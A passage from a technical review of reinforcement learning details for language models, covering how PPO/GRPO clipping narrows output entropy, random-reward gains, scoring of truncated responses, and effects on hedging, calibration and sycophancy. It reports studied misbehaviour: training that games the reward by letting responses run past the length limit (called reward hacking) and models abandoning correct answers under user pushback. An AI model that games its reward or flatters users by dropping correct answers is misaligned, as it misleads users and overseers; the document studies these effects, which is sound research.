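Another test varied the clipping in a single update of Qwen2.5-3B, using real rewards. After one ordinary update, the researchers copied the model and AdamW's internal state. They then made the second update four ways from the same data: with no clipping, with only the upper limit, with only the lower limit, and with both. The upper limit alone lowered average entropy by 0.0016, and the lower limit alone raised it by 0.0005. Each limit moved entropy in the same direction when the other was also on. These changes are tiny, but a training run makes hundreds or thousands of updates.

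Real rewards also reduce entropy on their own, because training makes wrong lines of reasoning less likely. Without the upper limit, entropy rose under random rewards but still fell under real ones. A developer who removes that limit can therefore expect the model's answers to keep narrowing, but more slowly.

To test whether the remaining variety was useful, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct three times under each of three settings and sampled 32 answers to every problem in four mathematics tests. The table gives averages over the tests, with the standard deviation across training runs.

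| Clipping | Problems with at least one right answer in 32 (%) | Average accuracy of single answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits at 0.2 | 53.5 ± 2.7 | 38.0 ± 1.0 |
| No lower limit | 50.2 ± 4.7 | 35.6 ± 1.8 |
| No upper limit | 58.5 ± 2.6 | 38.2 ± 3.1 |

Removing the upper limit let the model solve more problems at least once, but didn't make a typical answer more accurate. A user would gain little from this when asking a question once, but would see more meaningfully different approaches when asking for several attempts. The gains came from the harder competition problems. On the easier problems in MATH-500, the share solved at least once was slightly lower without the upper limit, though it varied widely between runs.

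The researchers then trained a smaller model with 15 combinations of clip limits. With settings that left entropy higher, the model tended to solve more problems within 32 attempts, but the accuracy of single answers showed no clear relation to entropy. A developer who monitors only average accuracy could therefore choose clip limits that make a model repetitive and not notice.

### Random rewards and a habit of writing code

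If the clip favours common tokens even when rewards are random, training on random rewards should strengthen whatever a model already tends to do. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported an example in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems and gave each response a reward of 1 or 0 at random, with equal probability. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4 percent, compared with a rise of 29.1 points when they trained on correct rewards.

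The model's style changed as well. Before training, 65 percent of its answers contained Python code. It couldn't run the code, so it predicted the output and continued from there. After training on random rewards, the share of answers containing code rose to as much as 95.6 percent.

This habit happened to be useful. Before training, the model got 60.9 percent of its answers right when it wrote code and 28.0 percent when it didn't. If both figures had stayed the same, the shift toward code would have raised overall accuracy by about 10 points, or roughly half the observed gain. The researchers say that less repetition may also have helped.

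Most Llama and OLMo models never wrote code, and random rewards generally failed to improve them. One OLMo model wrote code in 98 percent of its answers but was right less often when it did. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a post by one of the co-authors, the effect depends on the starting model having well-defined habits that work.

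The random reward could not have favoured code directly. If most rewarded answers contain code, so do most penalized ones, and GRPO's advantages average zero. Shao and colleagues proposed that the preference came from the clip. Their slides on *Spurious Rewards* (2025) give the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. Its upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the clip never removes an upward push. It removes downward pushes once the probability falls below 0.68, so on balance it favours the token. Park and colleagues place more emphasis on how the upper limit holds back rare tokens, but common tokens gain under both accounts.

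Shao and colleagues tested the explanation by removing the clip in three ways. One was to switch it off in the code, and the other two were to adjust the batch sizes so that the code made only one update per batch. Without the clip, the code-writing habit did not grow as it had before, and accuracy did not reliably improve over 650 steps. However, results varied widely between seeds, and some runs improved by chance. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version of the paper, but their revised abstract of February 2026 presents the clip as the explanation.

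### The challenge to the clipping explanation

In December 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same model, training problems and main settings, and reached a different conclusion. In their runs, accuracy sometimes declined with the clip and often improved without it. The clip never acted on more than 0.2 percent of tokens.

They calculate that, at their settings, the part of the training signal that doesn't involve the clip is at least 17 times as large as the clip's upper correction, and they conclude that the clip can't be supplying a useful signal. But under random rewards, the larger part is noise that averages out, while any consistent bias from the clip accumulates. If the clip's correction always pointed the same way, it would overtake noise 17 times its size after about 300 independent samples. The clip's small effect on one response therefore doesn't rule out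 a large effect over a whole run.

Their experiments are more convincing. A Llama model already trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 was trained further on random rewards without a clip. Its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6 to 76.6 percent within 100 steps, but at around step 150 its gradients became extremely large and its performance dropped sharply. The same model also improved with the clip, which suggests that the clip kept training stable but wasn't needed for the gain.

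Chen and colleagues propose that stronger models benefit more because random rewards do less damage to them. If 12 of 16 responses are right, correct rewards would put the right responses a combined 3 points above the group average. Random rewards remove those 3 points on average, so the expected benefit to right answers is zero, however many of the 16 are right. The random fluctuations do shrink as right answers come to dominate the group. Smaller fluctuations can explain why strong models have steadier results, but not why their accuracy goes up.

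Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that random rewards could considerably raise or lower a model's reasoning accuracy under GRPO and PPO, while accuracy stayed flat under simpler methods such as RLOO. In a toy problem with no language model, GRPO favoured choices that were already likely, but the basic policy gradient did not. This supports the idea that the algorithm strengthens existing habits, although GRPO differs from the basic method in more than its clip.

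Memorization may also explain the gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen models were pretrained on test problems, so reinforcement learning could raise their scores by drawing out memorized answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the network's internals and also attributes the gains to memorization. Shao and colleagues' results on AIME 2025 fit this explanation. Its problems were written after the models' training data ended, and rewards other than the correct one changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Chen and colleagues reply that the Llama model gained too, but they also report signs of contamination in both its base model and its teacher, which weakens their argument.

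The two sides disagree mainly about accuracy and largely agree about entropy. Chen and colleagues also found that entropy fell with the clip and rose without it. Accuracy sometimes improved in both cases, so falling entropy doesn't explain the gain. The evidence that the clip strengthens a recognizable habit is weaker, because it comes from how often one model wrote code, in runs that varied a great deal from seed to seed.

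### Updates that go past the limit

A token's probability can still change after the clip removes the token's gradient. Other tokens' updates can move it because they change the same parameters, and so can momentum, AdamW's running average of recent gradients. Fontana and colleagues prove that when the clip reduces the gradient to zero, this average keeps moving the parameters in the same direction, further past the limit.

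With a common setting, the optimizer's running average of the gradient keeps 90 percent of its previous value at each update. If a steady gradient dropped to zero, the next step would be about 90 percent as large as the last, the one after that 81 percent, and so on. Five such updates would move the parameters almost as far as four full steps. Clipped tokens have zero gradient beyond the limit, so they can't correct this drift until the code samples a new batch.

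Training can therefore overshoot the stopping points of 0.012 and 0.96. A developer who lowers the clip limit to restrain a model may get less restraint than expected, especially when making many updates per batch. Fontana and colleagues don't measure how much this overshoot changes a model's style. It doesn't cancel the clip's effect on entropy, at least over a single step, because Park and colleagues still found that effect when they tested one update using AdamW with its accumulated averages. Fontana and colleagues suggest that developers might do without the clip, because GRPO can also train successfully with one update per batch, in which case the clip never acts. Chen and colleagues' Llama run suggests that removing the clip is risky when developers still make several updates per batch.

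### Low entropy and stated confidence

Chen and colleagues describe the outputs of clipped training as "more confident and deterministic". By "confident" they mean that the policy puts most of its probability on a few tokens, not that the model tells users its answers are certainly right.

Entropy does not measure how confident a model sounds. A model that starts every answer with "I'm not sure, but" has almost no entropy at that point, yet it always hedges. A model that chooses evenly between "Certainly", "Definitely" and "Without a doubt" has higher entropy, about 1.10 nats, but sounds certain every time. Calibration is separate from both entropy and tone, and tightening the clip did not change it in Bereket and Leskovec's forecasting experiment.

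These clipping experiments measured variety, accuracy and the use of code, but not hedging, warmth or flattery. If clipping also affects those habits, the direction of the effect should depend on the starting model. If hedging doesn't affect the reward, narrowing would make a model that hedges in 80 percent of its answers hedge more often, and one that hedges in 20 percent hedge less often.

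## How answers cut off at the length limit are scored

A response that reaches the maximum length is cut off, usually before it gives a final answer. Scoring such responses as wrong trains the model to finish sooner, while leaving them out of the update removes the penalty for not finishing.

### One group of eight

Suppose that of eight responses in a group, three are right, three are wrong and two hit the length limit. For simplicity, the advantage here is the reward minus the group's mean reward, with no division by the standard deviation.

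If the checker scores the cut-off responses as wrong, the mean is 3/8, or 0.375. Leaving them out is called overlong filtering, and programs do it in two ways. Some drop the cut-off responses before computing the mean, which is then 3/6, or 0.5. Others compute the mean from all eight responses, then set the advantages of the cut-off ones to zero.

| Rule | Right | Wrong | Cut off | Sum over the group |
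|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score as wrong | +0.625 | −0.375 | −0.375 | 0 |
| Drop before the mean | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Drop after the mean | +0.625 | −0.375 | 0 | +0.75 |

When a group's advantages add up to more than zero, a response with an advantage of zero becomes less likely, because probabilities must add up to 1. The covariance formula for average length also applies to the share of cut-off responses. With a step size of $\eta$, that share changes by −0.094$\eta$ when the checker scores them as wrong, by zero when the code drops them before computing the mean, and by −0.023$\eta$ when it drops them after. Dropping them after computing the mean keeps only part of the pressure to finish that comes from scoring them as wrong. The fraction kept equals the share of the group that hit the limit, so if one response in 16 does, 1/16 of the pressure remains.

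The same choice arises for agents, which can run out of turns as well as tokens. *Video-o3* (2026), which describes a model that searches long videos for clues, computes advantages from the whole group, then sets them to zero for attempts that exceed either limit.

### Finishing early and never finishing

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, show that when cut-off responses earn zero, the average reward on a question is a product:

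$$J=P(\text{finished})\times P(\text{right}\mid\text{finished})$$

In the group of eight, the share of all responses that are right is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. A model can raise this share by finishing more often or by getting more of its finished answers right. Dropping cut-off responses before taking the mean leaves only the second factor. If the model then starts finishing only half its responses and gets 60 percent of those right, the mean used in training rises from 0.5 to 0.6, but the share of all responses that are right falls from 0.375 to 0.3.

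Under this rule, the share of cut-off responses can grow over many updates even though the covariance was zero. The covariance calculation describes one update and treats all the responses of each kind alike. When a response is going badly, stopping with a wrong answer has a negative advantage and running on to the limit has an advantage of zero, so training favours running on. When a response is going well, training favours finishing, but most such responses finish anyway, so this effect can be weaker.

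*EasyPPO* (2026) reports an extreme case. With cut-off responses filtered out of training for both the policy and the value model, the reward among finished responses rose, but the share that hit the limit approached 100 percent, so the overall reward stayed low. The value model had learned to predict the reward a response would get if it finished, without accounting for the risk that it wouldn't. Training the value model on every response and filtering only the policy's updates restored some of the pressure to finish but didn't fully stabilize training. PPO without any filtering also collapsed repeatedly.

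Filtering doesn't always lengthen answers, because length can also correlate with correctness among the finished responses. Suppose the three right answers average 4,000 tokens, the three finished wrong ones average 6,000, and the limit is 8,000. By the same covariance calculation, one update shortens the average response under either rule, but scoring cut-off responses as wrong shortens it 1.75 times as much as dropping them before computing the mean.

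Filtering can also leave too little to learn from. When all the remaining responses in a group have the same score, their advantages are zero. If a model is right half the time, this happens in fewer than 1 percent of groups when all eight responses remain, but in half of groups when only two do. In a run that *What Broke & Why* describes, good responses often hit the limit, and filtering discarded most of the batch. The remaining responses in each group tended to have the same score. The reward stopped improving as a result, and raising the length limit fixed the run.

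### DAPO's gradual penalty

A developer can also make the cost of length rise gradually. *DAPO* adds the following term to the score of a response with $T$ tokens, where $L$ is the maximum length and $Z$ is the width of a penalty zone just below it:

$$R_{\text{length}}=\begin{cases}0 & T\le L-Z\\[2pt] \dfrac{(L-Z)-T}{Z} & L-Z<T\le L\\[6pt] -1 & T>L\end{cases}$$

DAPO's recipe limits responses to 20,480 tokens, penalizes length over the last 4,096, and gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. With the penalty, a right answer earns 1 up to 16,384 tokens, 0.5 at 18,432 and 0 at the limit. Even the longest right answer scores one point more than a short wrong one. A response that reaches the limit without an answer earns −2.

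The penalty and the filter can conflict. If the code filters out responses that hit the limit, it also discards their −2, so the penalty affects only responses that finish inside the zone.

The DAPO team argued that punishing sound reasoning for its length could confuse the model, and it found training much more stable with filtering. The team added its techniques one at a time. Filtering raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 30 to 36 percent, and the gradual penalty later raised it from 38 to 41 percent. Six points on this test is about two problems, and each gain may depend on the techniques already in place.

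*Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) extends the gradual penalty to open-ended tasks, where a reward model scores the answers and a policy may exploit it by writing too much. The penalties act on the final answer, which is the part of the response that a user reads. One reaches −1 at a set length. Another ties the answer's length to the length of the reasoning, so the model can't write a longer answer without also reasoning for longer.

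### Tests of leaving cut-off answers out

Researchers at Skywork AI (He et al.) compared all three rules. They started from a seven-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, and limited responses to about 8,000 tokens. In a closely related run with the same limit, about 40 percent of responses reached it at first.

When the researchers dropped cut-off responses before computing the mean, accuracy rose among finished responses but fell over all responses, and a growing share hit the limit. They call this "a form of reward hacking". When they scored cut-off responses as wrong, at first more responses finished and accuracy among those fell sharply. Dropping cut-off responses after computing the mean gave results in between, as the covariance predicts.

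All three models were equally accurate on AIME 2024 when He and colleagues allowed them 32,000 tokens, so filtering had brought no lasting gain. The team chose to score cut-off responses as wrong. After this first stage, their mathematics model was about as accurate as it had been at the start, but its average response had shrunk from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400.

When the team raised the limit in later stages, responses grew longer again and accuracy improved. In a separate comparison, a model trained with a limit of 8,000 tokens and then 16,000 reached about 60 percent accuracy, the same as a model trained with 16,000 from the start. The staged run saved about 100 hours of training.

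Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, found instead that filtering helped when the limit was short. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model at NVIDIA on mathematics problems in four stages, with limits of about 8,000, 16,000, 24,000 and 32,000 tokens, and ran each stage with and without filtering. The benefit was clear in the first stage, when about 30 percent of responses initially hit the limit, smaller in the second and almost absent in the third. In the fourth, the model trained without filtering did better.

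| Test of the last-stage models | Filtered, 32,000 tokens allowed (%) | Unfiltered, 32,000 (%) | Filtered, 64,000 (%) | Unfiltered, 64,000 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.2 | 71.4 | 72.4 | 73.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 62.3 | 63.5 | 64.5 | 64.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.0 | 53.5 | 53.5 | 54.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 45.1 | 48.0 | 45.7 | 48.7 |

The researchers attribute the unfiltered model's lead to its shorter responses, which more often fit within the limit. This explains part of the lead on mathematics, which shrank once both models had 64,000 tokens, but not the lead of about three points on the newer coding test, LiveCodeBench v6, which stayed the same. The mathematics differences are also small. The team estimates the standard deviation of an AIME 2024 score at about 0.7 points, so a gap of 1.2 could easily arise by chance. The results still count against an earlier claim by the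 developers of the DeepCoder model that filtering helps a model use a longer limit at test time.

The short first stage lowered accuracy at first but led to higher accuracy after the second stage. During the first stage, average answer length fell from over 5,000 tokens to around 4,000, and accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 48.4 to 44.6 percent. After the second stage, the model reached 56.7 percent, while one that had skipped the first stage levelled off at 51.8. The team thinks the tight limit forced the model to compress its reasoning, which left it more room for hard problems later.

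Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, tested filtering on two versions of Qwen3-8B, one only pretrained and one also trained to follow instructions. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, filtering improved accuracy substantially and responses became shorter. With a limit of 20,000, it helped little, and responses became longer than without it.

The researchers, most of them at Alibaba, also searched backwards from the end of each cut-off response for repeated text. Under the 20,000-token limit, many responses were stuck in a loop. Under the 8,000-token limit, more were still reasoning when they were cut off. As training went on, loops made up a growing share of the instruction-following model's cut-off responses. With filtering, that share fell and stayed low.

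This last result and the *EasyPPO* finding could both be true, although they look opposed, because a share of the cut-off responses can fall while their total number grows. A fault in the scoring may also have contributed. Liu, Liu and colleagues show a response in which the model gives the right answer, keeps writing until it hits the limit and still earns a reward of 1. When a checker accepts such responses, training without a filter rewards the model for failing to stop, and filtering removes that reward. If the checker gives every cut-off response a zero, filtering instead removes a penalty.

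Two other reports found little use for filtering out cut-off responses. In *rStar2-Agent* (2025), which describes a model that reasons with tools, filtering did not help and increased the share of responses that were too long. The developers went back to giving cut-off responses a negative reward, which they say made the model repeat itself less. In *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2025) tried filtering as one of several ways to encourage longer reasoning, but it lengthened responses only modestly. Across their methods, as responses grew longer, fewer tended to finish and accuracy usually fell.

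### Truncation as the only length penalty

Some developers cut responses off on purpose. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained two models that imitate R1, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and gave zero reward to any response longer than 4,000 tokens, with no other length penalty.

Under ordinary GRPO, the penalty shortened the larger model's responses but steadily lowered its accuracy on AIME 2024. The researchers attribute the drop to the optimizer, not the penalty. At the start of training, nearly half the prompts had no successful responses out of 16, mainly because all 16 ran past the limit. The model learned nothing from these prompts, so it trained mostly on easy questions that it could already solve briefly. Tighter limits also made the advantages noisier.

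The team divided advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group's, raised the upper clip limit, and replaced prompts whose responses all had the same score. The first change alone recovered about three points of accuracy at a similar length. Without the third change, responses settled at about 2,000 tokens, although the limit was 4,000. With it, they first became shorter and then grew to use more of the limit.

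With all three changes, average response length over five sets of mathematics problems fell by 77 percent for the smaller model and 69 percent for the larger one, and neither lost accuracy on any set. The responses stayed short even without the pressure that had shortened them. The tests allowed 32,000 tokens, but the larger model averaged 3,230 on AIME 2024, down from 13,241. Another model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, did lose accuracy with the same recipe. With a limit of 6,000 tokens, its responses became 55 percent shorter, but its AIME 2024 score fell from 66.4 to 63.5 percent. The researchers suspect that the public training problems were too easy for it.

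The larger R1-style model also wrote far fewer words such as "Wait", "However", "Hmm" and "Not sure". The researchers counted these words and the reasoning steps on AIME 2024, treating passages separated by blank lines as steps. The last two columns below are one count divided by the other.

| Model | Steps per response | Such words per response | Words per step, right answers | Words per step, wrong answers |
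|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 461 | 207 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| After training | 118 | 51 | 0.26 | 0.62 |

The researchers present the fall from 207 words to 51 as a reduction in overthinking. Most of the fall reflects shorter responses, since the rate per step barely changed, from 0.45 to 0.43. But the words became rarer in right answers and more frequent in wrong ones. If that pattern holds beyond 30 competition problems, readers can better judge from the shorter reasoning whether an answer is right.

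A fixed length limit penalizes long answers to hard problems that need the length as well as to easy ones that don't. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) avoids this by shortening responses only when every response in a group is right. The extra length is probably redundant in that case, because the model already solves the problem reliably. The code cuts off any response that is unusually long for the group and rescores it, normally as a failure. In a group of 16 with one such response, the long one gets an advantage of about −0.94 and the others about +0.06 each, before any division by the standard deviation. Without the cut, all 16 advantages would have been zero.

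### A practitioner's case against filtering

In *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, the blogger kalomaze argues that training shouldn't filter out responses that run too long, because nobody removes them when a person uses the model. "Masking does not induce pressure", kalomaze writes, because training can't teach a model to avoid a situation that the code always ignores.

kalomaze adds that dropping responses after the mean creates two biases, because the cut-off responses still affect the baseline for the others but receive no update themselves. The post also quotes the documentation of verl, the training library behind DAPO, according to which DAPO's best run didn't use filtering. The documentation's reason is that filtering somehow overlaps with the gradual penalty. kalomaze objects that they do different things, since only the penalty makes long responses less likely.

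In the post, kalomaze cites Open-R1, Hugging Face's attempt to reproduce R1, as a practical warning. Its developers called filtering out cut-off answers essential to stability, then found that rewards rose while test scores fell. kalomaze suspects the filter, since harder problems need longer reasoning and so have more of their answers cut off and discarded. But kalomaze concedes that too many other things could have caused the drop to be sure, and Hugging Face reported that larger batches fixed it.

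The argument about pressure is right for responses dropped before the mean is computed. Dropping them afterwards leaves some pressure, as the group of eight shows, and He and colleagues' intermediate results fit that. The post grants that a gradual penalty might shorten responses enough that the filter rarely removes any, which would be a reason to combine the two. But it also says that the penalty may be too weak for this, and that many programs copy DAPO's filter without its penalty.

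### Why the results conflict

The length limit explains much of the disagreement. Under a limit of 8,000 tokens, many cut-off responses are unfinished reasoning, and scoring them as wrong penalizes some that would have reached a right answer. Under a limit of 20,000 or more, a larger share are loops that would never have produced an answer. Scoring those as wrong is accurate, and filtering them out removes a useful training signal against looping. This fits the NVIDIA team's results, in which the benefit of filtering faded as the limit rose, and the Alibaba team's results at both limits.

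It doesn't explain why the Skywork and NVIDIA teams disagree at 8,000 tokens, where similar shares of their responses hit the limit. Differences in their starting models and training questions may be the reason. Chen, Min and colleagues found that the model Skywork started from averaged 7,634 tokens for right answers on AIME 2024 and 19,420 for wrong ones, so a limit of 8,000 would probably cut off most of the wrong answers and a sizeable minority of the right ones. On problems like these, scoring a cut-off response as wrong is usually correct. NVIDIA's first stage used simpler questions, most of which R1 could answer in 2,000 to 4,000 tokens. Responses that ran past 8,000 tokens on those questions may have been more likely to end correctly, so scoring them as wrong may have misled the model more often.

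"Filtering" also covers rules with different effects. In Skywork's comparison, overall accuracy fell when the code dropped truncated responses before calculating the mean, but kept rising when it dropped them afterwards. Two teams that both report overlong filtering may therefore have given their models different incentives.

A developer could find out which case applies by letting a sample of cut-off responses continue well past the limit. If many reach right answers, the limit is too short or the scoring is too harsh. If most reach wrong answers or never end, filtering them out would mainly remove the training pressure on the model to stop.

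## Whether these effects reach hedging and other conversational traits

Most of the experiments so far trained small models on mathematics, where a checker grades a single final answer. Chatbot users notice other traits, such as whether the model admits doubt or backs down when they object. There is little evidence that training code affects those traits, and much of the available evidence points to other causes.

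### What counts as hedging

A reasoning model asked for 17 × 6 might write "Wait, is that right?" while working, then tell the user "The answer is 102" and state 95 percent confidence. Another might reason without hesitating and then write "I think it's 102, but I could be mistaken." Doubt in the reasoning, hedging in the answer, and low stated confidence are separate traits, and researchers measure each differently.

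*CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) measures doubt in the reasoning by counting words and phrases such as "probably", "might" and "I suspect", but also "roughly" and "often". Its list omits "wait", the word that studies of reasoning models most often track. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) looks for qualifications in the answer, and extracts only phrases that would fit any topic, such as "my tentative answer is". *SELFDOUBT* (2026) collects hedging words separately from verification words, and takes the model's stated confidence from the text after its reasoning.

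### Words of doubt during training

*Anti-Length Shift*, the January 2026 paper whose method shortens answers to problems a model already solves, also examined why those answers grow longer. It looked at questions that the model got right in every attempt at the start of GRPO training. The advantages for these questions were all zero, so the questions should have had no direct effect on the model. The answers still grew longer, for both training and test questions.

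Words such as "wait" and "however" became more frequent at the same time. They increased most on hard problems, but also on problems the model always solved. *Anti-Length Shift* attributes this to spillover, where the model learns to stop and reconsider on hard questions and then does so on easy ones too. Each "wait" tends to start another stretch of reasoning.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test whether the training code contributed, because the researchers did not run a version without GRPO's divisions by length and by standard deviation. Answers to the easy questions also grew during supervised fine-tuning, which has no groups or advantages, so GRPO's code can't be the only cause of this pattern.

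Models often use words like "aha" and "wait" before reinforcement learning begins. Liu and colleagues found both in the answers of DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced "wait" through the training histories of many open models.

| Model | Training step | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens, before and after | MATH-500 accuracy, before and after (%) |
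|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 0 → under 0.01 | 10.8 → 91.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Fine-tuning on examples of reasoning | Under 0.01 → 3.25 | 35.8 → 89.5 |
| OLMo-3 7B | Later part of pretraining | 0.04 → 4.03 | 0.1 → 35.7 |
| OLMo-3 7B RL-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 5.07 → 12.68 | 52.3 → 84.9 |

In 17 of 18 reinforcement learning runs that started from a model that did not use the word "wait", the word remained almost absent, although accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points across all 18. The exception was a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which came to write it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens. By contrast, 13 of 14 models that learned from examples of reasoning started using the word.

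These results make it unlikely that the length division causes models to write "wait". Open-Reasoner-Zero's code includes that division, and Liu and colleagues trained their Dr. GRPO models without it, but "wait" stayed rare in both wherever Kou and colleagues could reproduce the published accuracy.

Reinforcement learning can still make a model use a word it already knows much more often, and the training set-up seems to affect whether this happens. OLMo-3's published recipe more than doubled the rate of "wait", but when Kou and colleagues trained the same starting model using GRPO without a KL penalty, there was no comparable increase. Their GRPO recipe also eliminated the word from a model that had learned it through fine-tuning. These comparisons are between whole recipes, so they can't show which difference was responsible.

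More words of doubt don't necessarily mean better answers. Liu and colleagues took questions on which R1-Zero sometimes reconsidered its work, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared the responses in which it reconsidered with the rest. In nearly half the comparisons, the responses with reconsideration were no more accurate. Reconsidering may still help, since a model may do it mainly when an attempt is going badly.

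Kou and colleagues tested whether words such as "wait" signal a mistake by inserting an arithmetic error into some partial solutions and leaving matching ones correct. After OLMo-3's reinforcement learning, these words became a better indicator of which solutions contained an error, but the model also used them more readily overall. A reader who takes every "wait" as a sign of a mistake will therefore sometimes be wrong.

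No known study has changed one line of training code and measured the effect on words of doubt in the reasoning or qualifications in the answer. Bereket and Leskovec ran such a test for stated probabilities and showed that dividing by the standard deviation of rewards pushes forecasts toward 0 or 100 percent. Dividing by response length could affect words of doubt indirectly, because a model that learns to write longer wrong answers might use more of these words in them. An easy first check would be to count these words in the outputs of models trained with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO.

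### From mathematics to conversation

A habit learned on mathematics can carry over to other tasks, but the extent depends on the prompt. After OLMo-3's reinforcement learning on mathematics, its use of "wait" rose from 4.62 to 17.10 per 1,000 tokens on grade-school word problems. On MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects, the rate rose only from 0.03 to 0.22 when the prompt included the test's standard worked examples. The model people use also goes through other training. In OLMo-3's Think models, which had first learned from examples of reasoning, later training changed the rate by less than a fifth. In a fine-tuned model from Xiaomi's MiMo family, however, it rose from 3.77 to 6.65.

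The goblin habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality, which shows that conversational quirks can spread too. But each implementation detail may have a stronger or weaker effect in conversation. Chat replies often vary less in length than attempts at a competition problem, which can run from 1,000 to 20,000 tokens. If the replies to a prompt run from 150 to 300 tokens, dividing by length can change a token's weight by at most a factor of two.

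Dividing by the standard deviation may matter more in conversation than in mathematics. A reward model can score acceptable replies slightly differently because of their tone, and the division magnifies those differences, as in the goblin example. The KL penalty's estimator could also matter more, because developers who use a reward model have more reason to keep the penalty. These are predictions from the formulas, and experiments on conversational models have mostly changed the reward rather than these details.

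### When correcting one bias shifts another

The clearest example of conversational traits changing together comes from *Reward Bias Substitution*, in which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on general chat prompts. The reward was a reward model's score minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, and they trained four models with different random seeds at each penalty. They then tested factual accuracy and stated confidence on 1,000 trivia questions, and measured sycophancy with follow-ups such as "are you sure?"

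| Measure | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reply length, in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Calibration error | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Share of right answers dropped after pushback | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

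The penalty shortened replies as intended, but it also made the model more overconfident, mostly by lowering its accuracy. Between the first column and the last, the gap between average confidence and accuracy grew by 19 percentage points, 15 from lower accuracy and 4 from higher stated confidence. The size of the accuracy loss is uncertain, since accuracy at the largest penalty has a 95 percent interval of 0.29 to 0.52. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

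A simplified model in the paper shows how a penalty on one trait can move another. If traits follow a joint normal distribution and the reward is linear in them, a length penalty of $\lambda$ changes the average of another trait $\phi$ by

$$\Delta\phi=-\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}(n,\phi)$$

where $n$ is length in hundreds of tokens, $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty, and the covariance is the one in the reference model's replies. If hedged replies tend to be longer, penalizing length also removes hedges. Lamparth and colleagues suspect that this happened in their experiment, because earlier work found that reward models mark down hedged answers even when they are correct. However, they did not count hedges, so the explanation remains untested.

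The same formula predicts that a length penalty could increase some kinds of sycophancy. The team collected 14,375 replies from eight models to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. After adjusting for the model and the prompt, replies that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so penalizing length should favour endorsement. The training experiment doesn't contradict this, because it measured a different behaviour, namely whether the model abandoned factual answers under pressure.

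A length penalty is part of the reward, so none of this shows an effect of an implementation detail. But the covariance doesn't depend on why replies got shorter. If removing the length division shortens a chatbot's replies, hedges could disappear with the extra words. Liu and colleagues compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO on length and accuracy, which would not reveal a loss of hedges.

Tests on a fixed set of replies would also miss it. Lamparth and colleagues prove that even a perfect measure of quality on such a set can't always distinguish a successful correction from one that moved the bias elsewhere, because the trained model writes different replies. In one example, a published correction cut the average correlation between reward and length across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. But when the reward models chose among 64 replies to the same prompt, the average size of the correlation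 within each set of replies rose from 0.103 to 0.116. None of the 30 published corrections the team reviewed came with enough evidence to rule out a shift to another trait.

### When sycophancy appears

If a trait is present before reinforcement learning, the code for that stage didn't create it but can strengthen or weaken it. Two studies of the stage at which sycophancy appears have partly conflicting results.

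Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of models from five families. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a claim such as "I think the answer is B", and recorded the probability of each option. This let them separate how firmly a model held its answer from how far the claim moved it:

$$\text{push}=\log\frac{p_0(\text{own})}{p_0(\text{claimed})}-\log\frac{p(\text{own})}{p(\text{claimed})}$$

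Here $p_0$ is the probability without the claim and $p$ is the probability with it. The model can switch to the claimed answer only if the push is at least as large as the model's initial lead (the first term). If the push is 1.5, a model with an initial lead of 1 may switch, while one with a lead of 2 keeps its answer, even though the claim influenced both equally.

Claims in the prompt already influenced every pretrained model, and a professor's claim did so more than one from an unreliable source. But when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", pretrained models mostly kept their answers. Every version with further training dropped its answer more often than its pretrained counterpart did, even when it had been confident in that answer.

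Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied 741 versions of models from 30 training histories. They gave each model a moral dilemma and a first verdict written for it. The user then disagreed or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict. In most of the histories, models already changed their verdicts under disagreement before post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. In OLMo-3 7B, an opposing opinion raised the chance of a changed verdict by 24 percentage points at the end of the first pretraining stage, and by 59 points soon after developers added instruction-style data.

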